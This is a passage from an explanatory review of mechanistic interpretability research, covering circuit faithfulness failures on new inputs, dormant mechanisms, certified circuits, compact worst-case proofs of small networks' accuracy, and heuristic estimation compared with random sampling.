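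In the bracket models, the largest directions seem to have captured coarse information such as whether a depth is odd or even. This is all the head needs in a sequence that never nests deeper than two levels, because only depth 1 is odd and only depth 2 is even. When depths 1 and 3 both occur, the head also needs the finer differences that the simplification removed. At shallow depths, an eight-dimensional simplified model made much the same mistakes as the original, and both often attended two levels too high or too low. Beyond depth 10 their mistakes differed, and the simplified model failed at depths 11 and 12 in cases that the original got right.

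Friedman and colleagues think fitting the simplification on a wider sample would help in some cases, for example by including deeper sequences when choosing the typical values. But a network can represent an important feature weakly, perhaps because the feature was rare in training or hard to compute, and a procedure that keeps the strongest features would still drop it. The wider sample would also have to include the new kind of input, which the person making the claim may not have.

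Neuroscientists have had the same problem. They used to study the retina by showing animals simple bars and grids. Some retinal neurons respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, so nobody could have discovered their function with those stimuli.

Friedman and colleagues tested whether the gaps appear on more practical text by training four-layer transformers to predict the next character of Java programs. They simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, counting only characters the original model predicted correctly. Predictions stayed the same consistently less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go programs than on Java programs. Deeper nesting in Java programs did not lower the rate, perhaps because programmers leave other clues to which bracket comes next.

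The gap was small for spaces and for Java's reserved words, which a model can often guess from the nearby text, and larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the program. Simplifying one head, which apparently copies earlier names, cut agreement on repeated names to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the unfamiliar languages. So the simplified versions were least trustworthy where the model has to follow a precise rule, which is the kind of behavior researchers most often choose for circuit studies. The models were small, and simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger gaps than simplifying single heads.

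### Circuits on other versions of a task

The account of the indirect object identification circuit stops matching the model on a changed prompt. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for such failures systematically in GPT-2 small and two models with seven to eight billion weights. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter but keeping the rule that gives the right answer. For each variant, an automated method scored every connection in the model by its estimated effect on the output, averaged the scores over the prompts and kept the top 5% of connections.

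They measured the faithfulness of a circuit C to the full model G as

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)]

where m is the average logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, and ∅ is the model with every connection ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model on this measure. They then tested each circuit on the other variants of its task. In entity binding, one of the four tasks, the model reads which object is in which box and has to name the object in a given box.

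| Task | Pairs of variants | Circuits transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways, but each pair involves two tests, and 172 of the 272 tests (63%) succeeded. The both-ways figure also depends heavily on entity binding, which supplies three quarters of the pairs.

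Rai and colleagues count a circuit found on variant A as failing on variant B if it scores lower there than B's own circuit by more than the measurement noise. Scores can exceed 1, because a circuit may favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does. If B's own circuit scored 1.3 and A's circuit scored 1.0, A's circuit would count as failing even though it matched the model on average. The counts therefore include some shortfalls that may not matter, and the individual scores are more informative. In one of the larger models, the circuit for naming the first object in the list scored 0.93 on its own variant and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object, though most people would hardly notice the change in the question.

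Bolukbasi and colleagues' advice would suggest finding the circuit on a varied mixture of prompts. Rai and colleagues tried a mixture of addition and entity binding. A circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and one found on entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as the specialized circuits did on their own tasks. But 98% of its connections were also in at least one of the specialized circuits, so it was apparently two mechanisms joined together. The varied prompts gave a circuit that covered more of the familiar inputs, but its high score did not show whether it contained one mechanism or two, or which one a new prompt would use.

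To address this, Rai and colleagues group prompts by which connections matter for each one, then find a circuit for each group. This separated the variants in the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction. For the other pairs, the groups did not show consistently clearer structure than random groups. Nobody yet has a good way to assign a new prompt to a group.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) draw a more pessimistic conclusion in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences in which a model must make a verb agree with its subject. In GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. They argue that because people can phrase a task in unlimited ways, a circuit that covers the whole task may be unattainable, and nobody can reliably predict what changing a known circuit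 will do on an unseen template. In one of their examples, an intervention designed on one sentence to favor plural verbs made the model favor singular verbs on another.

They also tested sparsely connected models from Gao's team, hoping that a model with fewer connections would use one circuit for every template. Circuits for different templates did overlap more as connections became scarcer. But circuits for unrelated tasks also overlapped more, so the models may have been reusing the same few parts for different purposes.

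### Several circuits with the same score

Circuits that share few connections could still do the same job. For new inputs, it matters whether they do, because researchers usually have only one circuit and don't know how many others would have passed the same tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the network outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If we ablate B by setting it to 0, A still produces the right output, and B does the same if we ablate A. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} therefore all have perfect faithfulness. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't single one out, since {A} and {B} are the same size.

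Interventions on single parts show which circuit matches the full network. Setting A to 0 in the full network changes nothing, because B still produces the same output, but setting A to 0 in the circuit {A} forces the output to 0. Only {A, B} behaves like the full network under all such changes. Now suppose that an unfamiliar input makes A equal to 1 and B equal to 0. The network and the circuit {A} both output 1, but the circuit {B} outputs 0. Although {A} and {B} were equally good on every familiar input, a researcher who happened to find {B} would predict the wrong output for this one.

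This kind of ambiguity is common in small networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) enumerated the possible explanations of networks trained on toy tasks and found several circuits that reproduced a network's behavior with zero error. It also found several interpretations of what a single circuit computes.

Evidence from larger models is more divided. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits that did the same job in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, so the choice among them would matter fairly little. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that analysts could reasonably make differently, and the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain groups of neurons in pretrained models and found that alternative circuits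 were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence. If models tend to have lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs, an account is more likely to have alternatives there.

Some of the variation between runs comes from the search methods. The most widely used automated method finds noticeably different connections when researchers draw new prompts from the same templates. Wu, Tonin and Cevher reduced this variation by scoring connections in a more principled way, without making the circuits less faithful.

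They also found that faithfulness scores on single prompts become extreme mainly when the full model barely prefers one answer to the other. They call this variation "largely benign", which seems right as a defense of the circuits. But it also means that a single prompt's score is a poor guide to whether the account holds for that prompt, and someone asking about one new input wants to know exactly that.

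### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers use faithfulness scores to choose among candidate circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that the same automated method had found for the same task. It scored faithfulness by how close a circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, it measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model or, for one task, the correct answer. On four tasks in pretrained models, the circuit scored as more faithful did worse on the other prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

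In the misjudged pairs, the circuit with the better score did worse by only about one to two percentage points on average, so many of these pairs were nearly tied. Some disagreement is also unavoidable, because similar probabilities don't always give the same top answer. The errors were more serious when the researchers ablated connections by setting them to zero instead of copying in activations from another prompt. The worse circuit then had the better score in 38% to 44% of pairs, and for one method the average gap was about 12 points.

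Geng and colleagues trace the errors to the ablation. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes what the parts inside it receive, so the score depends partly on how well the circuit works with the replacement values. They took 100 pairs of circuits that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, the better circuit then scored higher, both on the prompts used to choose the signals and on new ones.

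All the prompts in this study came from the same tasks, so it provides no direct evidence about new kinds of input. It does show that the score can be wrong about familiar ones. Ablation puts a network in unusual conditions, but not the ones an unfamiliar input would create.

### A mechanism that never ran

All these tests compare an account with the network on inputs that somebody ran. Suppose a network contains a mechanism that is active on one input in 1,000,000, and researchers check their account on 10,000 random inputs. The probability that the mechanism is active in at least one check is

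1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

The other 99% of the time, the account can leave out the mechanism and still get a perfect faithfulness score. Seeing that score should therefore only slightly lower someone's estimate of the chance that such a mechanism exists, for example from 10% to about 9.9%.

Checking an account's faithfulness on random inputs is a form of testing that compares the account with the model, rather than the model's answer with the right one. Like ordinary testing, it can therefore miss mechanisms that are rarely active. Researchers would need about 3 million checks to have a 95% chance of activating this one even once.

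Even if one of the 10,000 checks did activate the mechanism and the account failed on it, the average agreement would be 99.99%. Automated methods that average each connection's importance over the prompts would give the mechanism's connections a score near zero and leave them out. Researchers are more likely to find such a mechanism by looking at the worst individual cases than at the average. They can also search for inputs on which the account and the network disagree, as some have done for published circuits. The arithmetic above doesn't limit such a search, but the search needs some signal to follow, and a mechanism that is completely inactive on nearby inputs provides none.

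### Reading the weights instead

Dormant mechanisms leave no trace in a network's activations, but they are present in its weights all along. Take an invented neuron whose output is

max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2.5)

where each x is 1 if some feature is present in the input and 0 if it is absent. The neuron is active only when all three features occur together. If each occurs independently in 1% of inputs, all three coincide in one input in a million.

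In 10,000 checks, each feature would appear about 100 times, so researchers could study all three well. The neuron would almost certainly never activate, so singular value decomposition would discard it and ablating it would change nothing on these inputs. But someone who read its three weights and threshold could tell when it would activate without running any inputs.

Real networks are much harder to read this way. The weights don't specify what x₁, x₂ and x₃ stand for, and researchers usually work that out from activations on some dataset, which brings back the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found. A large model also has an enormous number of neurons, and a dangerous neuron that is silent on the familiar data looks just like a useless one there. Building an account without data removes one source of error, but simplifying the network can introduce others. One-hot attention, for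 example, is a simplification that doesn't depend on any dataset, yet it misdescribed the bracket models on deep nesting.

### Circuits with guarantees

Two recent methods replace some of this uncertainty with proof. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, deal with circuits that change when someone changes the examples used to find them. Their method works with any automated search:

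1. Take the dataset of examples and delete each one at random with probability p.
2. Run the search on what remains, and record which parts of the network it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Keep a part if the searches select it in more than a share τ of the runs, rule it out if they leave it out in more than that share, and otherwise abstain, which also keeps it out of the circuit.

With 99.9% confidence, every decision to keep or rule out a part would be the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples, where r is the following value rounded down:

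log(1.5 − τ) / log p

The default settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, give r = 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. With larger datasets and other settings, r reaches 59.

The guarantee covers only the dataset used for the search, not the circuit's behavior on new inputs. The method's stability can even make rare mechanisms harder to find, because once a part has been ruled out, adding one example on which that part is decisive provably won't bring it back.

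The evidence on new inputs is experimental. Anani and colleagues found circuits for 100 categories of ordinary photographs and tested them on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers find unusually hard. Ordinary circuits reached 60% accuracy, certified ones reached 94% with fewer parts, and the full model reached 7%. But they tested each circuit only on images of its own category, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on crocodiles. A circuit that is right 94% of the time where the model is right 7% of the time is also a poor description of the model. It may well have isolated the features that define a crocodile, but anyone who used it to predict the model's reliability on these photographs would greatly overestimate it, an error in the same direction as with one-hot attention.

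Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove something closer to what a reliability claim needs. They start from a set of images and surround each with a small region that contains every image differing from it by no more than a fixed amount. They then require that the circuit's output stay within a tolerance δ of the full model's output for every image in those regions:

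‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for all z in the regions

Here f_G is the full model, and f_C is the circuit with everything outside it fixed at constant values. To check the bound, the method joins the circuit and the model into one network with a shared input and gives it to a verifier, a program that can prove bounds on a network's output over a whole range of inputs. The method removes parts of the model one at a time, as long as the verifier can still prove the bound.

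They compared this with the usual procedure, which removes parts as long as the circuit agrees with the model on sampled images. The table's second column shows the share of the resulting circuits that also met the bound throughout the regions. All the proven circuits met it.

| Images | Sampled circuits that held throughout | Average size, sampled and proven | Average time, sampled and proven |
|---|---|---|---|
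| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 parts | 0.2 s and 50 min |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.3 s and 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.1 s and 17 min |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 s and 3 min |

Most of the sampled circuits failed to match the model on at least one image that differed only slightly from those used to find them. The proven circuits needed only a few more parts, so better circuits existed, but the sampled checks could not identify them.

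Within its regions, such a proof also covers dormant mechanisms. If the circuit's output stays within δ of the model's when the rest of the model is held constant, nothing outside the circuit can move the output by more than δ on any image there, even a rare one. But the proof shows only that the circuit agrees with the model, and the model can still be wrong throughout those regions. The proof guarantees nothing outside the regions, which contain only near copies of existing images. Verifiers can't yet handle the largest models, although Hadad and colleagues expect the method to apply more widely as verifiers improve.

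## What the unexplained part does to a guarantee

Faithfulness scores are averages over tested inputs, so leaving out a mechanism that was idle on those inputs doesn't lower an account's score. A much stricter test is to use the account to prove that the network gets at least a certain share of inputs right. The proof can rely on whatever the account describes, but it must assume the worst case for everything the account leaves out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to networks small enough to check every step.

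### Assuming the worst

When Wang and colleagues tested their circuit, they replaced the outputs of the heads outside it with averages, which neither help nor harm much. In a worst-case ablation, researchers instead set the unexplained parts to whichever values harm the network's performance most. If the network still gives the right answer, no other values in those parts would change it.

The statement to prove has the form

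E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

Here M is the network, t is an input, l is its correct answer, and f scores the network's answer, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. E is the average over a stated distribution of inputs, and b is the guaranteed accuracy. A proof consists of a general argument that a certain calculation on a network's weights never gives a result higher than the network's true accuracy, and a record of that calculation for one particular network. The record is much longer than the argument, so the length of a proof is roughly the amount of arithmetic in the calculation.

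Two ways of proving a lower bound b on a network's accuracy require no understanding of the network. Running it on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most arithmetic, while doing no arithmetic proves only that the accuracy is at least zero. A mechanistic explanation is useful if it lets us prove a high b with much less arithmetic than running every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes such "compact proofs" as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation on accuracy and simplicity together.

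A mistaken account can't produce a false guarantee, because the general argument holds whether or not the account is correct. If the account misdescribes the weights, the mismatch goes into the worst-case part and b falls. In a 2024 talk, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross gave this as a reason for the method. People could trust explanations from an automated system without trusting the system, because they would only have to check the proof.

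### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks, which differed only in their random seed, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The networks saw fewer than 2.5% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences in training, and on average they got 99.92% of all sequences right.

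The head attends more to larger numbers and raises the logit of whatever number it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so if the two largest numbers in a sequence are 40 and 20, the head attends almost entirely to the 40. If they are 40 and 39, and the other two are much smaller, the 39 gets nearly a quarter of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers removed the part of the attention score that depends on position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. The copying fails for the smallest numbers, up to about 6, but only around 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of those.

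Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this account to different degrees. One relies on the head's output being a weighted average of what it copies from each number. Take the sequence 5, 40, 17, 30. The 5 and the 17 together can't do more harm than the worse of the two would alone, so the proof only has to check sequences made of 40, 30 and one of the others, such as 5, 40, 5, 30 and 17, 40, 17, 30. If the network gets all of these right, it must get the original right. According to Gross, this leaves about a million cases, and each takes far less work because the researchers multiply the weight matrices once and reuse the results.

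Shorter proofs also use the fact that numbers much smaller than the largest get little attention. Suppose the largest number is 40, and the researchers put every number up to 35 into one group. They take the highest attention that any number in the group gets, perhaps that of 35, and the most harm that copying any of them does, perhaps that of 12. They then check the network against an imaginary number with both properties. If the network still gives the right answer, it gets every sequence made up of 40 and numbers from that group right.

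The drawback is that sequences with a number between 36 and 39 count as failures, because the grouping doesn't cover them. With a gap of five for every largest number, about 23% of all sequences would count as failures for this reason alone, although the networks get nearly all of them right.

The table gives the average guarantee for the 151 networks. Its last column is a measure of how much each proof leaves unexplained.

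| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; runs every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Only sequences with at most three distinct numbers need checking | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Much smaller numbers can share one worst case | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Attention also depends almost entirely on a number's size | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
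| The same, with each weight matrix's error bounded separately | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 2¹² |

The second proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than running the network on every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Cutting the arithmetic by another factor of 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 more points. The networks' actual accuracy is the same in every row.

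### Counting what is left unexplained

Unexplained dimensionality is the number of values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behavior fully, assuming the account is right about its structure. For a proof that runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences, this is 64 scores per sequence, one for each possible answer, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ values.

The second proof treats the network as a few separate tables. One gives the attention each number gets from each possible last number, another gives the effect of copying each number, and a third gives the direct effect of the last number on the answer. Each has 64 × 64 entries. With two small tables for position, that makes 12,800 values, or about 2¹⁴.

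This is a huge reduction from 2³⁰, but the network has only 8,320 weights, and even the shortest proofs have to take as given between about half that many values and the same number. Gross and colleagues found no way to shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they think this is because they don't understand how the weights make the head copy. They know that it copies, but they still have to look up how well it copies each number.

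Understanding a network better doesn't always lead to a better guarantee. Among proofs of the same type, networks whose attention scores came closest to depending on size alone tended to get higher guarantees for the same amount of arithmetic. But across all types, proofs that used more of the mechanism gave lower guarantees, because every simplification discards something about which the researchers must then assume the worst. They see the loss as a sign of gaps in their understanding and expect it to shrink as interpretability improves.

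### How small errors grow

A network with several layers makes this loss much worse. Suppose an account describes each layer almost correctly, with an error of at most 0.01. The error in one layer's output goes into the next layer, which may magnify it and then adds an error of its own. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the general rule, which in simplified notation is

εₗ ≤ K · εₗ₋₁ + δₗ

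where εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, K is the most that a layer can magnify a difference in its input, and δₗ is the new error from that layer's description. If K is 2 and every δ is 0.01, the bound after each layer is 0.01, 0.03, 0.07, 0.15 and so on. After ten layers it is

0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 10.23

If the right answer's final score is 3 higher than the runner-up's but the error could be as large as 10.23, there is no guarantee that the right answer will stay ahead.

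In practice the error would usually be much smaller than the bound, because errors from different layers point in different directions and partly cancel, and a layer that can double some differences shrinks others. If the layers didn't magnify errors and the ten errors were random and independent, their total would typically be about 0.03. But we can't assume in a proof that errors cancel without showing why they do. Halving the error in each layer's description only halves the bound, whereas showing that each layer magnifies errors by at most 1.1 instead of 2 lowers it to 0.16.

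Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem inside a single layer. The table of attention scores is the product of four weight matrices. When they removed the part of each matrix that they understood, mostly the part that makes attention grow with a number's size, the leftovers looked like noise. To prove anything, they had to bound how much the product of these leftovers could change the comparison between two numbers.

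| How they bounded the leftover | Largest possible change |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four leftovers and look | 1.85 |
| Best method without multiplying all four | 5.67 |
| Most that the multiplied leftover can stretch any input | 10.7 |
| Most that each leftover can stretch any input, multiplied together | 43 |
| Overall size of each leftover, multiplied together | 2,732 |

On the same scale, the step from one number to the next is about 7, so the true error is about a quarter of a step, which is harmless. The last bound is nearly 400 steps, though the network works with only 64 numbers. The bound is so large because it assumes that each matrix passes its error to the next in the direction that the next one magnifies most. Matrices that look like noise almost never line up like that, but a proof can't rely on their looking like noise.

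Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and regard them as the main obstacle to the method. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, because the errors may simply be random. One way around this would be to estimate typical behavior instead of bounding the worst case, but the result would no longer be a proof.

### What a worst-case bound covers

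The guarantee is worth this trouble because, unlike a measured average error, it holds for every input in the stated domain, including untested inputs and any an adversary might pick.

The neuron with output max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2.5) is active on only one input in a million, so a faithfulness score will usually miss it. But if a proof doesn't describe the neuron, the researchers have to allow for its largest output, 0.5, on every input. With 1,000 undescribed neurons like it, they have to allow for a total of 500, as if all of them were active at once and pushed the answer the same way.

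Covering the whole domain also makes the guarantee less dependent on the mix of inputs, because the researchers can recompute it for any new mix. The second proof in the table certifies about 95% of the sequences, meaning the network is certain to get each of those right. If users entered only certified sequences, in any proportions, the guaranteed accuracy would be 100%, and if they entered only the rest, it would be zero. A tester who finds no failures on random inputs can't do this calculation, because they don't know which inputs the failures would fall on. Gross and colleagues warn that the recomputed guarantee may be poor if the new mix is very different from the one they designed the proof for.

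The gain is clearest when there are too many inputs to run. Gross and colleagues trained further networks to find the largest of up to 20 numbers. Running all the sequences of 20 would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The proof that requires running only sequences with at most three distinct numbers guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes, but the estimate from sampled sequences was 99.5%. Someone who only wants to know the accuracy on random sequences would do better to sample. The proof is useful to someone who expects unusual sequences, or who needs to be sure about a particular one.

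However, the guarantee covers only inputs in the domain, which excludes the number 64 and a fifth number in the sequence. The researchers had to train new networks for longer sequences. The guarantee also holds only for a property that someone can write as a formula, such as the largest of four numbers, and nobody has a formula for a harmful answer to a question in English. A smaller gap is that the proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact. Gross and colleagues left the effect of rounding in real computers for later work.

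### Networks that combine permutations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used the method to settle a disagreement about how small neural networks combine permutations. A permutation is a reordering of a set of objects, and doing one permutation after another gives a third. Researchers had trained networks with one hidden layer to work out the third from the first two, and two teams had published different explanations of how the networks do it. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed and combined the two explanations into a new one.

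To test it, they built an idealized network that follows the new explanation exactly. They calculated the right answer's lead in the idealized network and bounded how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. Whenever the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right. The idealized network has a symmetry that makes the lead the same for every pair of permutations, so the researchers needed to run it only once.

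The researchers trained 100 networks on the permutations of five objects, which give 14,400 possible questions. All the networks were essentially perfect when run on every question. With the new explanation, the researchers could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to run every question. For about half of the networks, they could guarantee nothing. They examined these and found that many didn't work the way the explanation describes, and that some, for example, lacked part of the claimed circuit.

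The networks' test scores did not reveal this, and interventions on their internals were not much better at exposing a wrong explanation. Wu and colleagues took a network for which they knew one of the older explanations was false, repeated the interventions that the explanation's proponents had used, and got similar results.

That older explanation gave a guarantee of 0% for every network, but this doesn't show that the explanation is worthless. It includes some true observations about individual neurons, and a clumsily constructed proof can fail to use what an explanation gets right. A low guarantee is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, even though a high one is strong evidence for it.

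### MLP layers

The networks that find the largest number have no MLP, which is a serious omission because MLPs do much of the computation in a language model. MLPs are hard to summarize because they have a nonlinear step in the middle. A series of matrix multiplications reduces to a single matrix, but not when a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, comes between them.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, managed it for a network that adds two numbers a and b and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers knew what went into the MLP and what came out, and had checked the step between them by running every input. Yip and colleagues discovered that the 512 neurons together approximate the integral

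∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c))

taken over a full circle of angles φ. Here c is a possible answer and k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron handles one angle and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, much as students approximate an area by hand.

This turns a question about a neural network into one about how well rectangles approximate a curve. Because the curve's slope is limited, the widths of the rectangles limit the error, and the researchers can read those widths off the weights. They could therefore bound the MLP's error without running all 3,481 possible inputs, and they found the same structure in another 150 networks. But their standard for a meaningful bound was modest, since it only had to show that the error was smaller than the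 quantity the MLP computes. The bound also applied only to the MLP's output, not to the accuracy of the whole network.

### Language models

In all of these cases people wrote the proof by hand for one task, which would be hopeless for a language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to derive a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that represents several layers with one shared list of features. The method treats each feature as if it acted alone. Where several features affect the same neuron, the proof keeps only the strongest and counts the influence of the others as error.

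The researchers tried this on a small language model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. The strongest feature made up only about 30% of the total feature influence on a typical neuron. Training the crosscoder to concentrate the influence raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in describing the model's activations. Concentrating it further made the descriptions less accurate. The resulting bounds were meaningful for a single MLP layer, but the errors for the whole model were too large to guarantee anything.

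In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) reached larger models by proving a more limited guarantee. They studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which are similar networks that imitate an MLP, in five models from GPT-2 to the two-billion-weight Gemma 2. For one layer at a time, they defined a region around a sentence's activations that also contained the activations they collected for reworded versions of the sentence. They then used a verifier to prove how far the autoencoder's or transcoder's output could be from the model's own anywhere in that region. Like the proven image circuits of Hadad and colleagues, these guarantees apply only close to known inputs.

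In GPT-2, the gap between the replacement and the model grew in later layers. Ladner and Althoff found actual points in these regions where the gap was large, so the growth was not just an effect of cautious bounds. They then retrained the autoencoder for one layer to keep the worst-case gap small, which lowered the proven bound by about 90%. Even so, they could guarantee that only two or three of the 20 features most active on the original sentence would stay in the top 20 throughout the region. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word with a synonym.

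Ladner and Althoff hope to verify a whole model by linking its layers, so that each layer's possible outputs fall inside the region already verified for the next layer. So far they don't. At the sixth layer of GPT-2, the verified region was about five times too small. They also point out that a replacement can match the model closely and still have no feature for something unsafe that the model represents.

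## Can knowledge of the mechanism beat random sampling?

A proof must cover the worst case for everything an explanation of the network leaves out, which is why the guarantees of Gross and colleagues fell below their networks' true accuracy. An alternative is to make a best guess about the unexplained part. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares this to guessing what fraction of π's digits are zeros. Nobody has proved that it is a tenth, but someone who knows of no pattern will guess a tenth, and will revise the guess if a pattern turns up.

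The center made such an estimate for the networks that find the largest of four numbers. The estimate roughly follows one of the proofs by Gross and colleagues, but approximates the leftover errors instead of bounding them. It came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees did.

A best guess can also be badly wrong, so it needs a standard to meet. *Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) uses random sampling because it works on any network and requires no understanding of it. The test is whether an estimate deduced from a network's structure can be as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation.

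### Deduction and induction

To show how a mechanistic estimate differs from sampling, the center describes a network that takes n bits as input. Suppose the only available explanation suggests that the average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A deductive algorithm should return 100/2ⁿ, which counts the 100 known outputs and assumes an output of 0 for every other input. With n = 20, that is about 0.0001.

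If the network always outputs 1, the sampler is right and the deductive algorithm is badly wrong. The center accepts this. It believes that such a network would have a short explanation, and that the algorithm may return 1 only when it has that explanation. The accuracy of an estimate then depends on how good the explanation is. The sampler does better here because it assumes that the 100 inputs represent the rest, but we can't assume that about a new kind of input.

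Deduction has the advantage when events are rare. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the structure of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

The center reckons that this estimate takes about 3 million samples, a million for each condition, while observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. (A million samples would turn up each condition only about once, so the figure would be rough.)

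Almost all of the gain comes from knowing that the conditions are independent. Suppose the other two conditions also hold on one in every thousand inputs where the first does. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁹, a billion times higher than the estimate. An account that missed this link would give false reassurance, and 3 million samples would almost certainly not include a single catastrophe that revealed the mistake.

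### The matching sampling principle

The average of a network's outputs on N random inputs has an expected squared error equal to the variance of the outputs divided by N. For a network that succeeds 90% of the time, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so 100 runs give an expected squared error of 0.0009, or a typical error of 3 percentage points.

The matching sampling principle is the center's conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least this well. It holds that every type of network has an estimation algorithm G, and that every network of that type has an explanation, roughly no longer than its list of weights, such that

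average over c of [G(c) − μ(c)]² ≤ average over c of Var(c) / N

G reads the weights and the explanation, and may take about as much time as N runs of the network. The input has two parts, a context c and the rest. For each context, μ(c) is the network's average output when the rest of the input varies at random, and Var(c) is the variance of those outputs. Without the context, the explanation could state the right answer for G to copy. An explanation of limited length can't list the answers for every context, so it has to describe something more general.

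G must also be mechanistic. The center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its rule of thumb is that a mechanistic algorithm avoids random sampling.

The center argues for the conjecture using the example of a logic circuit with 100 input bits. A simple gate-by-gate calculation gives a 50% chance that the circuit outputs 1, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling can detect the gap with about 10,000 runs. The center reasons that a gap too large to be chance must have a cause, and that an explanation can identify it.

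One possible cause is that gates share inputs. In the circuit (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃), treating the two brackets as independent gives a 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 chance of outputting 1, but the true chance is 1/8 because x₂ appears in both. Another possibility is that only ten of the 100 bits matter, and that 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. The explanation then only has to name the ten bits. The algorithm can run each combination once and get the exact answer, while a sampler with 1,024 runs would typically be off by 1.6 percentage points.

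With time for only 512 runs, the algorithm would do slightly better than sampling, because the outputs it hasn't checked are effectively random. This is why the principle requires only that mechanistic estimates match sampling in general. The center expects them to do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, which it thinks include trained ones.

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so the center also has a stronger "train and explain" version. According to this version, for any training procedure there is an explaining procedure that follows the training as it happens, takes about as long, and produces a good enough explanation. If this is true, training and explaining a model would together take roughly twice as much compute as training alone.

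### Surprise accounting

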